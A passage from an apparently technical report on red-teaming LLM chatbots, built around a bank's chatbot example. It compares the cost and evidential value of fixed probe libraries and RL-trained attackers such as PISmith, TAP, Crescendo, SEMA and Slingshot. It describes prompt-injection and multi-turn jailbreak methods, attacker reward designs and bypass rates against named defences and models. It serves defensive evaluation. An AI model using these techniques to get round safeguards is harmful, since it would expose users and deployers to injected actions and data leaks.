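The result changes if most of the failures are near-duplicates. Suppose half of the failures the library finds reveal a new weak point, but only one in ten of those the trained attacker finds do. A new weak point then costs $10 with the library and ten times the price of a failure with the attacker, so the attacker has to find 625 failures to break even. If only one in fifty of its failures reveals a new weak point, the running cost alone is $0.20 × 50, or $10 per weak point, so the attacker never becomes cheaper than the library.

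Even this overstates a narrow attacker's performance, because it assumes the attacker keeps finding new weak points at the same rate. An attacker that has come to rely on a few tactics will eventually stop finding any.

Timm and colleagues include a correction for near-duplicates in their cost estimates. They measure how many components each pair of successful attacks has in common, and multiply the cost by a redundancy factor. If there are $n$ equally successful attacks and every pair has the same overlap $r$, the factor simplifies to

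$$1+(n-1)\,r.$$

Ten attacks with nothing in common have a factor of 1, and ten with an overlap of one half have a factor of 5.5. The factor is easy to calculate for attacks built from labelled components, although two attacks with different components may still exploit the same fault. It would be harder to calculate for a trained attacker, which writes free text.

### A comparison in queries

*PISmith* (2026) provides real numbers for a similar comparison. It trained an attacker to write prompt injections and counted the queries to the target during both training and testing. The target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, a small open model trained to resist injections, and the test had 1,700 cases.

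The last column in the table is a rough calculation of total queries divided by the number of cases broken. It treats the average success rate across the 13 benchmarks as the average across cases and assumes one query per case for the static attack. The trained attackers got ten attempts at each case.

| Method | Training queries | Test queries | Cases broken | Queries per case broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
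| Static attack combining several tricks | 0 | 1,700 | 7% | 14 |
| TAP | 0 | 82,110 | 11% | 440 |
| PAIR | 0 | 74,460 | 16% | 270 |
| Search with a list of strategies | 0 | 194,140 | 21% | 540 |
| Plain GRPO | 15,000 | 17,000 | 13% | 145 |
| RL-Hammer, an earlier trained attacker | 30,000 | 17,000 | 70% | 40 |
| PISmith | 15,000 | 17,000 | 100% | 19 |

Search methods such as PAIR have to start again on every case, while PISmith trains once, using 15,000 queries. After training, it succeeded on 87% of single attempts, so each success took little more than one query. At that rate, its total queries, including training, would equal PAIR's after about 55 successes.

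The static attack cost even less per success. PISmith would need about 1,140 successes to match its cost per success, but the static attack broke only about 119 cases in the whole test. A team that chose by cost per failure alone would pick the static attack and miss 93% of the cases that a better attacker can break.

The count excludes the computing needed to train PISmith's attacker and to run the attacker models. It is also a poor measure of how varied the failures are. The attacker's instructions prescribed the same kind of pretext for every case, so 1,700 broken cases may reflect only a few weak points.

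### Reusing an attacker

The fixed cost matters less if the attacker also works on other targets, because $S$ then includes the failures it finds on all of them. PISmith's attacker trained on 100 cases from one benchmark and then succeeded on nearly every case in the other twelve. The target was the same model throughout, so this result shows transfer to new tasks but doesn't test transfer to other models.

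Transfer to new models is less dependable. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes a search that stores successful prompt injection strategies in a library. The most common strategy worked on several models, but another strategy's eight recorded successes were all against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Padmakumar and colleagues found that attackers trained against other models transferred less well to Gemma 3 12B than to Qwen3-8B on the training goals.

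When Wallace and colleagues replayed GPT-Red's attacks on versions of GPT that it hadn't trained against, the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. The bank, however, will usually move to a newer model.

The team can also use the formula to help decide when to retrain. Suppose the invented attacker's success rate falls from 10% to 1% after the bank upgrades its chatbot. Finding each failure now costs $2 instead of $0.20. If another $500 of training would restore the old rate, it pays for itself after about 280 failures. If the rate has fallen to 0.1%, finding each failure costs $20, and retraining pays for itself after about 25. The team can estimate the new rate with a few hundred attempts before deciding.

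Extra training can widen the range of tasks an attacker learns from instead of starting again with a narrow set. PISmith's attacker, trained only on office tasks, succeeded on 24% of single attempts against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Adding tasks from a second benchmark to its training raised that to 52%.

OpenAI can also spread the cost of GPT-Red in a way the bank can't, because it uses the attacks to train its own models.

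### Tests that budgets cut short

Cost often limits how thoroughly researchers can test a defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 420 cases for static attacks but only 40 for adaptive attacks, because running every adaptive attack on the full set was "prohibitively expensive".

Three of the study's six adaptive attacks train an attacker by reinforcement learning, with a new attacker for each pair evaluated. If a pair means one defence on one model, these attacks needed 54 training runs, because the study compared eight defences and an undefended version on two models.

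With only 40 test cases, small differences between defences mean little. On Llama 3.1 8B, adaptive attacks succeeded 3.75% of the time against the researchers' own defence and 5.00% against the best rival. Each defence faced six attacks per case, or 240 trials, so these rates represent 9 successes compared with 12. Even if a defence stopped one of the attacks in all 40 cases, its true failure rate against that attack could plausibly be as high as 7%.

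He and colleagues also chose the 40 cases because simple static attacks had already worked on them when the model had no defence. This is a sensible way to use a small budget, but the results don't estimate the failure rate on all 420 cases. Comparing the static and adaptive results also mixes the effect of adapting the attack with the effect of choosing easier cases.

Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks out of their leaderboard, partly because such attacks are often more complex and expensive. Their lower bound of $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore applies only to a search through their static attacks, and an attacker who adapts to the model's answers might pay less.

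## What a low score on fixed probes says about robustness

Suppose the bank's chatbot resists every attack in a probe library. The team now knows how it responds to those attacks, but customers and criminals will send others. Several studies have tested the same models with both fixed attacks and attacks optimised against the target, and the optimised attacks usually succeed more often. The gap varies a lot, and part of it can come from how the researchers count successes.

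### Fixed and adaptive attacks on three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports tests of three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests. Six of the attacks were fixed transformations, such as encoding the request or splitting it into pieces. Franco also used PAP, in which a model rewrites the request once to make it more persuasive, and TAP, which searches a tree of possible rewrites.

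A scoring model flagged apparent successes. Five judge models from different companies then checked each one, and Franco counted it only if at least four confirmed it. The judges checked only flagged answers, so the true success rates may be higher.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed transformations | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | Not tested |
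| Persuasion (PAP) | 235 of 7,826 (3.00%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.42%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.63%) |
| Tree search (TAP) | 667 of 7,826 (8.52%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.02%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.75%) |

The static attacks and tree search are scored differently on Opus 4.8, so tree search's apparent fifty-fold advantage is not a like-for-like comparison. The static percentage is calculated over individual attempts, with six for each intent ($6\times7{,}826=46{,}956$). The tree search percentage is calculated over intents, with one result for each after many queries.

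A fairer comparison counts intents in both cases. The 80 static successes came from at most 80 intents, or 1.0% of the total. Tree search succeeded on 667 intents, at least $667/80\approx8.3$ times as many. The ratio could be higher, because several transformations may have worked on the same intent. If all six worked whenever one did, the 80 successes would cover only about 14 intents, and the ratio would be about 48. For Fable 5, the ratio is at least 23.

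Tree search also had a larger budget. Franco's settings allow it up to 24 queries per intent if each search starts from a single prompt, compared with six for the static attacks. Even if every search on Opus 4.8 had used all 24, about 0.36% of its queries would have led to a success, which is twice the static rate. Tree search therefore did better, by a factor that could be anywhere from two to fifty depending on the denominator.

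### Feedback or fresh wording

Franco attributes the gap mainly to adaptation, but PAP, a persuasion attack that uses no feedback from the target, did almost as well as tree search on Fable 5.1.

About half of the successful tree searches on the two Fable models succeeded at the first step. In the usual form of TAP, the attacker writes its first prompts before seeing any answers. Some of tree search's advantage over the static attacks may therefore come from writing a new pretext for each request. On Fable 5, however, tree search succeeded on 393 intents and persuasion on only 33, so feedback or the extra attempts must have mattered there.

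Fable 5 also answered only 56% of the persuasion and tree-search attempts, while Opus 4.8 answered 91%. When Franco excluded the unanswered attempts, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 9.7% on Fable 5, so most of Fable 5's apparent advantage against this attack disappeared. Giving no answer does prevent harm, but a bank would want to know whether its chatbot also fails to answer customers' ordinary questions.

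Persuasion's success rate rose from 0.42% against Fable 5 to 7.63% against Fable 5.1, but Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a different attacker model, so the rise may not reflect a serious regression. Both attackers were open Qwen models with their refusals removed. Franco prompted them to attack and didn't train them by reinforcement learning.

A stronger attacker could explain part of the rise. Franco argues that it can't explain all of it, since tree search succeeded on fewer child-safety intents with the newer model (41, down from 76). Another of Franco's arguments is weaker because it relies on the two models having equal tree-search rates once unanswered prompts are left out, and the study's table gives 9.7% and 12.1%.

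Sending Fable 5.1 the prompts written for Fable 5 would settle much of this. Franco could do that without losing anything, because PAP doesn't use the target's answers. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which the study doesn't cover.

### Results from trained attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 defences. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. That result combines several kinds of attack, and the researchers used attackers trained by reinforcement learning against only four of the defences.

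| Defence | What it does | Result with an RL-trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds an optimised system prompt that discourages harmful answers | 98% success |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to disrupt its own processing of harmful requests | 100% success |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | Success in every case tested |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a piece of text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |

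The attacker made five attempts per session and received the target's response and a score after each one. GRPO updated the attacker's weights using the results of many sessions. The attacker also had a description of the defence. Against Data Sentinel, its scores stayed low until about the middle of training, when it found a few partial bypasses and quickly improved them. A team that stopped training before then would have concluded that the defence worked.

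The defences tested were published research, not finished products, and some of the attackers' goals were harmless. In the StruQ test, for example, the attacker only had to make the model print a chosen phrase. The defences didn't do what their designers had reported, but the results don't measure the risk to any particular chatbot.

For the other eight defences, Nasr and colleagues used an evolutionary search and human attackers. The most striking result came from GPT-5 Mini, which they tested without a defence and with seven different ones. A fixed attack template never succeeded against any of these eight versions, while the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases. The fixed test therefore couldn't show which version was safest, although a single template is a much weaker test than a whole library.

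### One benchmark, two kinds of attack

*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) ran fixed attacks and an RL-trained attacker on the same benchmark. In each case, the user asks the model to do something with a piece of text that contains an unrelated instruction. The attack succeeds if the model follows that instruction. The targets were four versions of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. The researchers trained a separate attacker for each version using the PISmith method.

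| Version of the target | At least one of six fixed attacks works | At least one of ten PISmith attacks works |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% |
| Defended with GRPO | 15.0% | 61.2% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% |

PISmith had ten attempts at each case and the fixed attacks had six, but that difference is too small to explain the result for Meta-SecAlign. If the fixed attacks were independent and equally strong, ten of them would break about $1-0.711^{10/6}\approx43\%$ of cases, less than half of PISmith's 94.0%. The PISmith test also used 1,024 cases, while the benchmark as a whole used about 9,100.

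SecOPD did much better than the other defences. Meta-SecAlign learns from pairs of complete answers, one that ignores the injected instruction and one that follows it. SecOPD instead gives feedback on every token of the model's own answer. During training, the model answers a prompt that contains an injection. A frozen copy of the original model then processes the same prompt without the injection and computes the probability that it would have written each token of that answer. Tokens that make sense only as a response to the injection get low probabilities, so the model learns to stop writing them.

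SecOPD's training data contained only simple injections, with no attacks optimised against the model, but the training still generalised, at least to PISmith. This is evidence against a strong claim by Nasr and colleagues that training on fixed attacks doesn't generalise and that the training loop has to include optimised attacks. Peng and colleagues say that stronger attackers may still break the model.

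How much the 9.0% means depends on how good the attacker is. *PISmith* shows that attackers can differ widely even when all of them are trained by reinforcement learning. Against the small version of Meta-SecAlign, PISmith's attacker succeeded on 87% of single attempts, while one trained with plain GRPO succeeded on 5%. Against GPT-5-nano, in a test of agents that use software tools, the figures were 95% and 11%, and the fixed attacks never worked.

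Almost every early attack failed, and the attacker trained with plain GRPO settled into repeating the few that had worked. PISmith's training pushes the attacker to vary its attacks when its output becomes too predictable, and pushes harder when successes are rare. It also gives rare successes more weight in the update. On Meta-SecAlign, the attack success rate fell from 87% to 9% without the push for variety and to 57% without the extra weight on rare successes. A team that had used plain GRPO would have reported that the model resisted an RL-trained attacker and badly overestimated its robustness.

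### Why there is no conversion factor

In the SecOPD experiment, the four versions ranked in nearly the same order under fixed attacks and PISmith, although the undefended model and Meta-SecAlign were almost tied under PISmith. A library score could therefore help the bank choose between defences even if it understated the risk. But the better defence under one kind of test can also be the worse one under the other.

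*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two defences that teach a model to treat an attacked prompt like a clean one. One trains the model to produce the same output for both, and the other trains it to have the same internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. These are the success rates of prompt injections against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

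| Defence | Fixed attacks | RL-trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Same output | 4.4% | 57.4% |
| Same activations | 29.6% | 37.0% |

A team that looked only at the fixed attacks would have chosen the defence that did worse against the trained attacker. But the two columns come from different sets of tasks, which may explain part of the reversal.

He et al. found a much smaller gap when they compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack against each of several defences. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On another, the adaptive attacks' average was 11.5 percentage points higher. Even these gaps may overstate the difference, since the adaptive attacks were tested only on the easier cases.

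The bank's team therefore can't predict how its chatbot would do against an adaptive attacker by multiplying a library score by some standard factor. It has to test the chatbot against such an attacker.

### Passing for the wrong reason

A target can also score well on fixed attacks without being robust. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight open models, first plain and then disguised with fixed jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for disguised ones, so the plain rate was already more than half the disguised rate. But three of the models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave fewer unsafe answers when the requests were disguised.

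These three models may have learned to recognise jailbreaks. That is useful, but a model that reacts only to the disguise may also refuse a harmless request that looks similar. A model may also give a safe answer because it didn't understand the disguised request. Attacks that encode the request produced unsafe answers at most 15% of the time, compared with 36% for role-play and templates, and Maple and colleagues suggest that some models may have failed to decode the text. If so, making a model better at decoding could make it less safe, as seems to have happened with the early ChatGPT model in garak's comparison.

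The judge may also have failed to understand some of the answers, and its errors are hard to correct for. On a set of answers labelled by people, it wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The rate must be lower across the whole benchmark, because otherwise the judge would have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers, even if none were unsafe. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as precise and put more trust in comparisons between models.

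### Worst-case and typical-case robustness

Supporters of fixed tests can fairly point out that a successful optimised attack proves that a failure exists, but doesn't show how often customers will run into it or how many real attackers would find it.

Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the target fails when it receives input $x$. The typical-case failure rate is the average of $q$ over $D$, the inputs that the chatbot actually receives. The worst-case failure rate is the highest value of $q$ among $A$, the inputs that an attacker could send:

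$$R_{\text{typical}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[q(x)],\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\max_{x\in A}q(x).$$

If a tester finds an attack that works 60% of the time, the worst-case success rate is at least 60%. A better attacker may raise that lower bound. Failed attacks don't give an upper bound, because there is always another input to try. This is why Nasr and colleagues write that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

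A library score doesn't measure the typical case either, because the library's prompts aren't a random sample of what customers send. It comes closest to doing so for people who copy a jailbreak from the internet and paste it into the chat. They may well be the most common kind of attacker the bank faces. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters they could bypass are still useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

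Their human competition, which had more than 500 participants, shows how much the two rates can differ. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But most individual submissions failed. In one challenge, GPT-5 Mini had a simple defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions worked. A developer could truthfully report that more than 99% of those attacks failed, even though some succeeded.

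Which rate matters more depends on how much harm one failure can do. If the chatbot is occasionally rude, the bank mostly cares how many customers see it. If the chatbot can move money, even one working attack is a serious problem, because whoever finds it can reuse or sell it. The typical-case rate would then rise too, since other attackers would start using it.

Rare failures matter even when nobody is attacking. If the team checks 1,000 randomly chosen customer conversations and finds no bad answers, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 bad answers in a million conversations.

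Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict such failures by estimating $q(x)$ for each query in a small test and looking at the largest values. These grow predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers can forecast failures for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they tested. The bank could use this method to plan for a launch. It would be less useful against a determined attacker, who searches for the worst input instead of sending a random sample of queries.

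### What a pass or a failure supports

A pass on a probe library shows that the target resisted the library's attacks under the settings tested, according to the judge used. If the team keeps the probes the same, rerunning them can also show that an update hasn't brought back an old fault. A pass is weak evidence of resistance to attacks outside the library, even when the library is large.

Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak. Up to 0.3% of all combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. There are more than 100 million possible combinations, so as many as 300,000 could work. Franco got hundreds of harmful answers from the same model, which is consistent with this result because an attack can produce some harmful answers without reaching the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

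The judge makes that threshold harder to reach. In a check against human labels, it missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks. If it missed the same share of every attack's successes, an attack that really worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69%, and Timm and colleagues wouldn't count it.

A failure on a probe library supports a much firmer conclusion than a pass does, as long as someone has checked the judge's verdict. The attack is already public, so anyone can copy it without skill or special equipment. Timm and colleagues make the same distinction about their minimum standard. A model that meets it may still be insecure, but one that fails it lacks protections that other companies already use. The bank should usually fix this kind of failure first, even if a trained attacker has found a more impressive attack.

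A pass against an RL-trained attacker is stronger evidence of robustness than a low score on fixed probes, but only if the attacker was capable of finding a weakness. The team can check this by training another attacker in the same way against an undefended version of the target. In the SecOPD experiment, that attacker succeeded on 97.9% of cases, which makes the 9.0% success rate against SecOPD more convincing. Without this check, a low score may only mean that the attacker was poorly trained. The result is also weaker evidence about other attackers if the target learned from this one, as GPT-5.6 did from GPT-Red.

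A failure against an RL-trained attacker shows that the target isn't robust to every input, but it doesn't show how many separate faults there are or how likely an outsider is to find one. The attacker may have needed thousands of queries or inside information to find the attack. But anyone who gets hold of the text may be able to use it without either, so the bank can't dismiss the failure just because the test gave the attacker an advantage. The team should try the attack on the finished chatbot, with its filters and spending limits in place, to see what the attack can do there.

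## What each method shows about long conversations

A customer can keep talking to the bank's chatbot for an hour, so the team also needs to know how the chatbot behaves over many messages. Conversations are harder to test than single messages because earlier messages change what later ones mean. A customer who writes "And how do they usually do that?" may be asking how banks detect fraud or how fraudsters avoid detection, and a filter that checks only the latest message can't distinguish the two.

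The number of possible conversations also grows with every turn. If the target can give five different answers to each message, and the tester writes one follow-up to each answer, there are $5^5=3{,}125$ possible conversations after five messages and almost ten million after ten. A tester can explore only a tiny fraction of them, so the results depend heavily on how the tester chooses the next message.

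### Multi-turn probes in garak and PyRIT

garak has a common template for probes that use the target's last answer to write the next message. A conversation ends when it reaches a limit (ten calls by default), when the detector finds a success, or when the probe's own stopping rule applies. If garak collects several answers to each message, it drops the duplicates and continues from every answer that remains.

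To stop these branches from multiplying forever, garak caps the total number of attempts. It also sends the second message in every branch before sending a third in any, so a scan with many branches can hit the cap while its conversations are still short. With five distinct answers each time and a cap of 100 attempts per opening message, the scan would end partway through the fourth messages.

garak's Foot In The Door probe (FITD) starts with a safe request and makes each later one a little worse, hoping that the target will keep complying. It is off by default, like the GOAT probe. garak's GOAT probe also draws only five goals at random unless the tester changes the setting. If all five fail, the true success rate across goals could still plausibly be as high as 45%, since $0.55^5\approx0.05$.

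Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* lists six attacks in PyRIT. In three of them, an attacker model writes each message after reading the target's last answer. The simplest repeats this loop until a judge reports success or the turns run out. Crescendo begins with harmless questions and escalates gradually. If the target refuses, Crescendo removes that exchange from the attacker's memory and tries another approach. The third, TAP, is a tree search. The other three attacks use no attacker model. One sends a fixed list of messages, one requests a forbidden answer in pieces, and one interrupts a voice model while it speaks.

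A fixed list of messages is easy to rerun after an update, but its third question may make no sense if the target refused to answer the second. An attacker model can adjust its wording, but it has less control over the course of the conversation because tools such as PyRIT mostly fix the control flow in code, as *AJAR* (2026) points out. For example, the attacker can't decide to send ten more messages to build trust unless the programmer has allowed for that.

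When a multi-turn probe succeeds, the bank's team can see in the log which message the chatbot complied with. The team should still read the answer. In one of Microsoft's demonstration runs, the goal was to get the chatbot to explain how to pick a lock. The judge scored an answer 0.85 and counted it as a success, although it wrote in its explanation that the answer didn't say how to do this.

### Which message earned the reward

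Reinforcement learning can train an attacker to plan over several turns. The state is the goal $g$ plus the dialogue so far, and the action is the next message:

$$s_t=(g,x_1,y_1,\dots,x_{t-1},y_{t-1}),\qquad x_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t).$$

The reward usually comes only after the last answer. GRPO then calculates one advantage for the whole conversation and applies it to every message.

An attacker might chat about the weather, set up a story and then make its request. If the target complies, training makes all three messages more likely, including the one about the weather. If the target refuses because the last message was clumsy, training also discourages the story, even though it may have been a good idea. Working out which actions deserve the reward is called the credit-assignment problem.

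*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each message contributes by removing one earlier exchange from a successful attack, keeping the final message and having the target answer it again. The new answer was safe for 47.1% of the removed exchanges. The other 52.9% were redundant by this test, but ordinary GRPO would have given them the same reward as the others.

These shares are rough. The target's answers vary, so an exchange can look essential just because the target happened to refuse when it was removed. If two messages have the same effect, removing either one changes nothing, so both look redundant.

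Their method, TRACE, replaces the shared advantage $A_i$ of conversation $i$ with

$$A_{i,t}=m_{i,t}\,A_i+\text{(a penalty if the target refuses message }t),$$

where the weights $m_{i,t}$ average 1 over the conversation. In a successful conversation, an earlier message gets more weight if removing it makes the final answer less harmful. Three set-up messages might get weights of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6, for example. In a failed conversation, TRACE puts more of the blame on messages that strayed from the topic, or that were unusually blatant or unusually tame for that stage. It raised the attack success rate by about 25%, in relative terms, over the best earlier attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The price is an extra answer from the target for every earlier message in every successful conversation.

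Bullwinkel and colleagues reward each message according to the answer it receives. This gives the attacker quick feedback, but a harmless opening question gets little reward even if a later success depends on it. They partly correct for this by adding a second score, a judge's rating of how well the attacker's messages escalate as a series.

### Writing the whole conversation in advance

*SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the problem by having the attacker write all its messages before the conversation starts. The attacker doesn't have to learn how to react to every possible answer, so it has much less to explore. SEMA doesn't really solve credit assignment, though, because it treats the conversation as one long action and reinforces a useless message in a successful plan as much as the others.

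The reward depends on the target's final answer $y_T$. A judge scores how well the answer matches the original goal, how risky it is and how much detail it gives, each from 0 to 1:

$$R=\tfrac12\,\text{alignment}\times(\text{risk}+\text{detail}).$$

The alignment score is meant to prevent intent drift, in which a conversation that began with a harmful goal becomes harmless. A risky, detailed answer to the wrong question might score 0.9 for both risk and detail but 0.1 for alignment, giving a reward of 0.09.

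When Feng and colleagues left alignment out of the reward, the average success rate fell from 67.5% to 50.4%. When they rewarded any answer that wasn't a refusal, the attacker learned to ask harmless questions. The target never refused, and the judge found no successful attacks.

Longer plans helped up to a point. Of the limits tested, seven turns worked best and ten did worse. The researchers suspect that their three-billion-parameter attacker was too small to write ten good messages in a row.

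*CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps SEMA's design and its reward from the final answer, and adds rewards for variety. One favours strategies that are rare among the other attacks on the same goal, and another discourages reuse of the same personas and framings. An attack earns these extra rewards only if it works fairly well. In a small test without that threshold, the attacks became more varied but the success rate fell from 66.7% to 41.3%. A judge labels the strategies message by message, but the resulting reward still applies to the whole conversation, so CoFiBreak mainly addresses diversity collapse and leaves SEMA's credit assignment unchanged.

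The table gives ASR@10 on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, and on part of HarmBench.

| Attacker | Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | Claude Opus 4.6, AdvBench | Claude Opus 4.6, HarmBench | GPT-5-mini, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoFiBreak | 98.8% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 20.0% |
| SEMA | 97.1% | 24.4% | 24.5% | 26.9% |
| Crescendo | 85.8% | 36.0% | 40.9% | 17.7% |

CoFiBreak was trained only against Llama 3.1 8B. Against that model on AdvBench, its attacks were 2.1 times as diverse as those of SEMA, the strongest competing method. When Song and colleagues compared equal numbers of successful attacks on three leading models, CoFiBreak's attacks used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct strategies as SEMA's.

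CoFiBreak's 71.0% success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 is impressive, since it had never trained against that model. But the test used all 520 AdvBench requests, and CoFiBreak had trained on 80% of them. HarmBench is the fairer test, and there CoFiBreak leads Crescendo by 12 percentage points, compared with 35 on AdvBench.

Crescendo was probably also at a disadvantage. In the SEMA experiments, interactive attackers such as Crescendo wrote their messages while talking to GPT-4.1-mini, and Feng and colleagues then sent the same messages to the other targets. The CoFiBreak paper reports the same single-attempt scores for Crescendo on Llama 3.1 8B as the SEMA paper, which suggests that the CoFiBreak researchers reused these conversations. If so, Crescendo never got to respond to Claude's answers, even though responding to the target is the main point of the method.

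CoFiBreak generates each of its conversations in only about 0.05 seconds, but these attacks are static, so they can't show what would happen if a persistent customer read the chatbot's refusal and thought of a better reply.

### Short commands instead of persuasion

In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained an attacker called Slingshot. It has no tools but talks to an agent that does, such as one that manages an inbox or bank records. Slingshot tries to persuade the agent to do something it would normally refuse, such as handing over somebody's personal data. A program checks whether the agent carried out the action, so a lenient judge can't create false successes.

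On 41 tasks it hadn't trained on, Slingshot succeeded in 67.0% of attempts, compared with 1.7% for the same model before training. Nellessen and Kachman chose tasks on which the untrained model nearly always failed, which keeps the 1.7% low but can't explain such a large rise. On tasks solved at least once, the expected number of attempts before a success fell from an average of 52.3 to 1.3. These two averages may cover different tasks, because each excludes tasks the attacker never solved.

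Slingshot learned to write short commands in the style of a system instruction, rather than the elaborate social engineering the researchers had expected. They conclude that an attacker can push the agent into a mode where its safety training fails without having to persuade it.

There is some good evidence that this reflects the target. In a separate run, the attacker could send only one message of up to 1,024 tokens, and it still settled on about 70. Its best success rate was 73.1%, compared with 77.4% for the version that could send several messages. Without a penalty for gibberish, the attacks often grew to the full length, but mostly through repetition.

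However, in the multi-turn version, Slingshot could send at most three messages of 64 tokens each. A refusal anywhere in the conversation halved the reward, and the reward fell by 60% if the agent ended the conversation. An attacker that succeeded by changing its approach after a refusal would receive half the reward of one that succeeded at once. Because each extra message risked a refusal, the reward favoured quick attacks even if slower ones would also have worked.

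The commands also failed on some other models. Slingshot succeeded in 57.8% of attempts against DeepSeek V3.1 and 56.0% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in 1.0% against Llama 4 Maverick, 0.3% against GPT-5 Nano and none against Claude 3 Haiku. Training accounts for only part of the Gemini result, because the untrained attacker with plain instructions succeeded in 40.7% of attempts.

Slingshot found a real weakness in its target, but the experiment doesn't show that persuasion is unnecessary in general. A better test would train an attacker against GPT-5 Nano, allow perhaps 20 messages and drop the penalty for refusals. If the attacker still learned only short commands, that would be much stronger evidence that persuasion is unnecessary.

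### Extra messages or extra attempts

Microsoft writes that multi-turn attacks tend to elicit harm more reliably than single messages but take more requests. The extra requests complicate the comparison, because a tester could instead use them to make separate single-message attempts.

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% with five turns and 35% with one, but this gap doesn't show that a five-turn conversation works better than five separate single-turn attempts. If each attempt had an independent 35% chance of success, at least one of the five would succeed $1-0.65^5\approx88\%$ of the time. That figure is too high, because real attempts on the same goal aren't independent.

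*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark from some of the CoFiBreak researchers, found that the advantage of multi-turn attacks grew with the number of turns. It compared one conversation with one message, so the longer attacks again used more queries. The researchers had also grouped the conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak needed, which may favour multi-turn attacks.

He, Wen and colleagues let single-turn methods call the target roughly as many times as multi-turn ones. These are some of the methods' success rates on HarmBench.

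| Method | Type | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Single-turn | 34.6% | 35.2% | 3.1% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Single-turn | 71.1% | 46.5% | 3.8% |
| Crescendo | Multi-turn | 64.2% | 22.6% | 10.7% |
| ActorAttack | Multi-turn | 34.6% | 29.6% | 40.9% |

AutoDAN-Turbo did best on the two easier targets, but both multi-turn methods beat it on GPT-OSS-20B. Conversations may therefore matter most when a model reliably refuses single messages, though the size of the advantage is very uncertain. Feng and colleagues tested the same two multi-turn attacks on GPT-OSS-20B and found the opposite ranking, with 35.2% for Crescendo and 14.1% for ActorAttack.

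Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) show in *MT-JailBench* how easily such rankings change. They ran five multi-turn attacks with each attack's original settings, allowing up to 50 interactions with the target. They then reran the attacks with at most ten interactions and counted a success only if three judges agreed. These are the results against GPT-5.

| Attack | Original settings and judge | Ten interactions, three judges | How it writes messages |
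|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 11.3% | Plans in advance |
| Foot In The Door | 71.1% | 7.6% | Plans in advance |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 25.2% | Responds to each answer |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 10.7% | Plans in advance |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 18.3% | Responds to each answer |

Crescendo went from last place to second. The two attacks that write each message in response to the conversation did best under equal conditions, although the others can also revise a message after it fails. Zhang and colleagues also found, when they swapped parts between attacks, that the way an attack generates its messages mattered more than its rules for retrying or restarting.

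Much of Foot In The Door's original score came from a permissive judge. Requiring all three judges to agree cut the attack's success rate against GPT-5 from 71.1% to 12.0% before any change to the budget. garak's version uses a refusal judge by default, so the bank's team should check whether the responses it counts as successes contain anything harmful.

### People as multi-turn testers

GPT-Red had lighter multi-turn training and does badly at some things people can do in a conversation. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) quotes a review of the study behind MHJ, a dataset of jailbreaks that people carried out over several turns. For MHJ, up to three people tried to get each harmful answer, two others reviewed the results, and GPT-4o filtered out answers that weren't harmful.

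According to the review, human testers succeeded far more often than any single automated attack, and more often than all of them combined, against every open-source defence in the study. Their success rate against one defence was 51.7% of requests. The review also notes that the testers' skills varied, that human testing cost more and that GPT-4o checked the two kinds of attack at different stages. The result is good evidence that the automated attacks missed failures, but weaker evidence of how much better people are at finding them.

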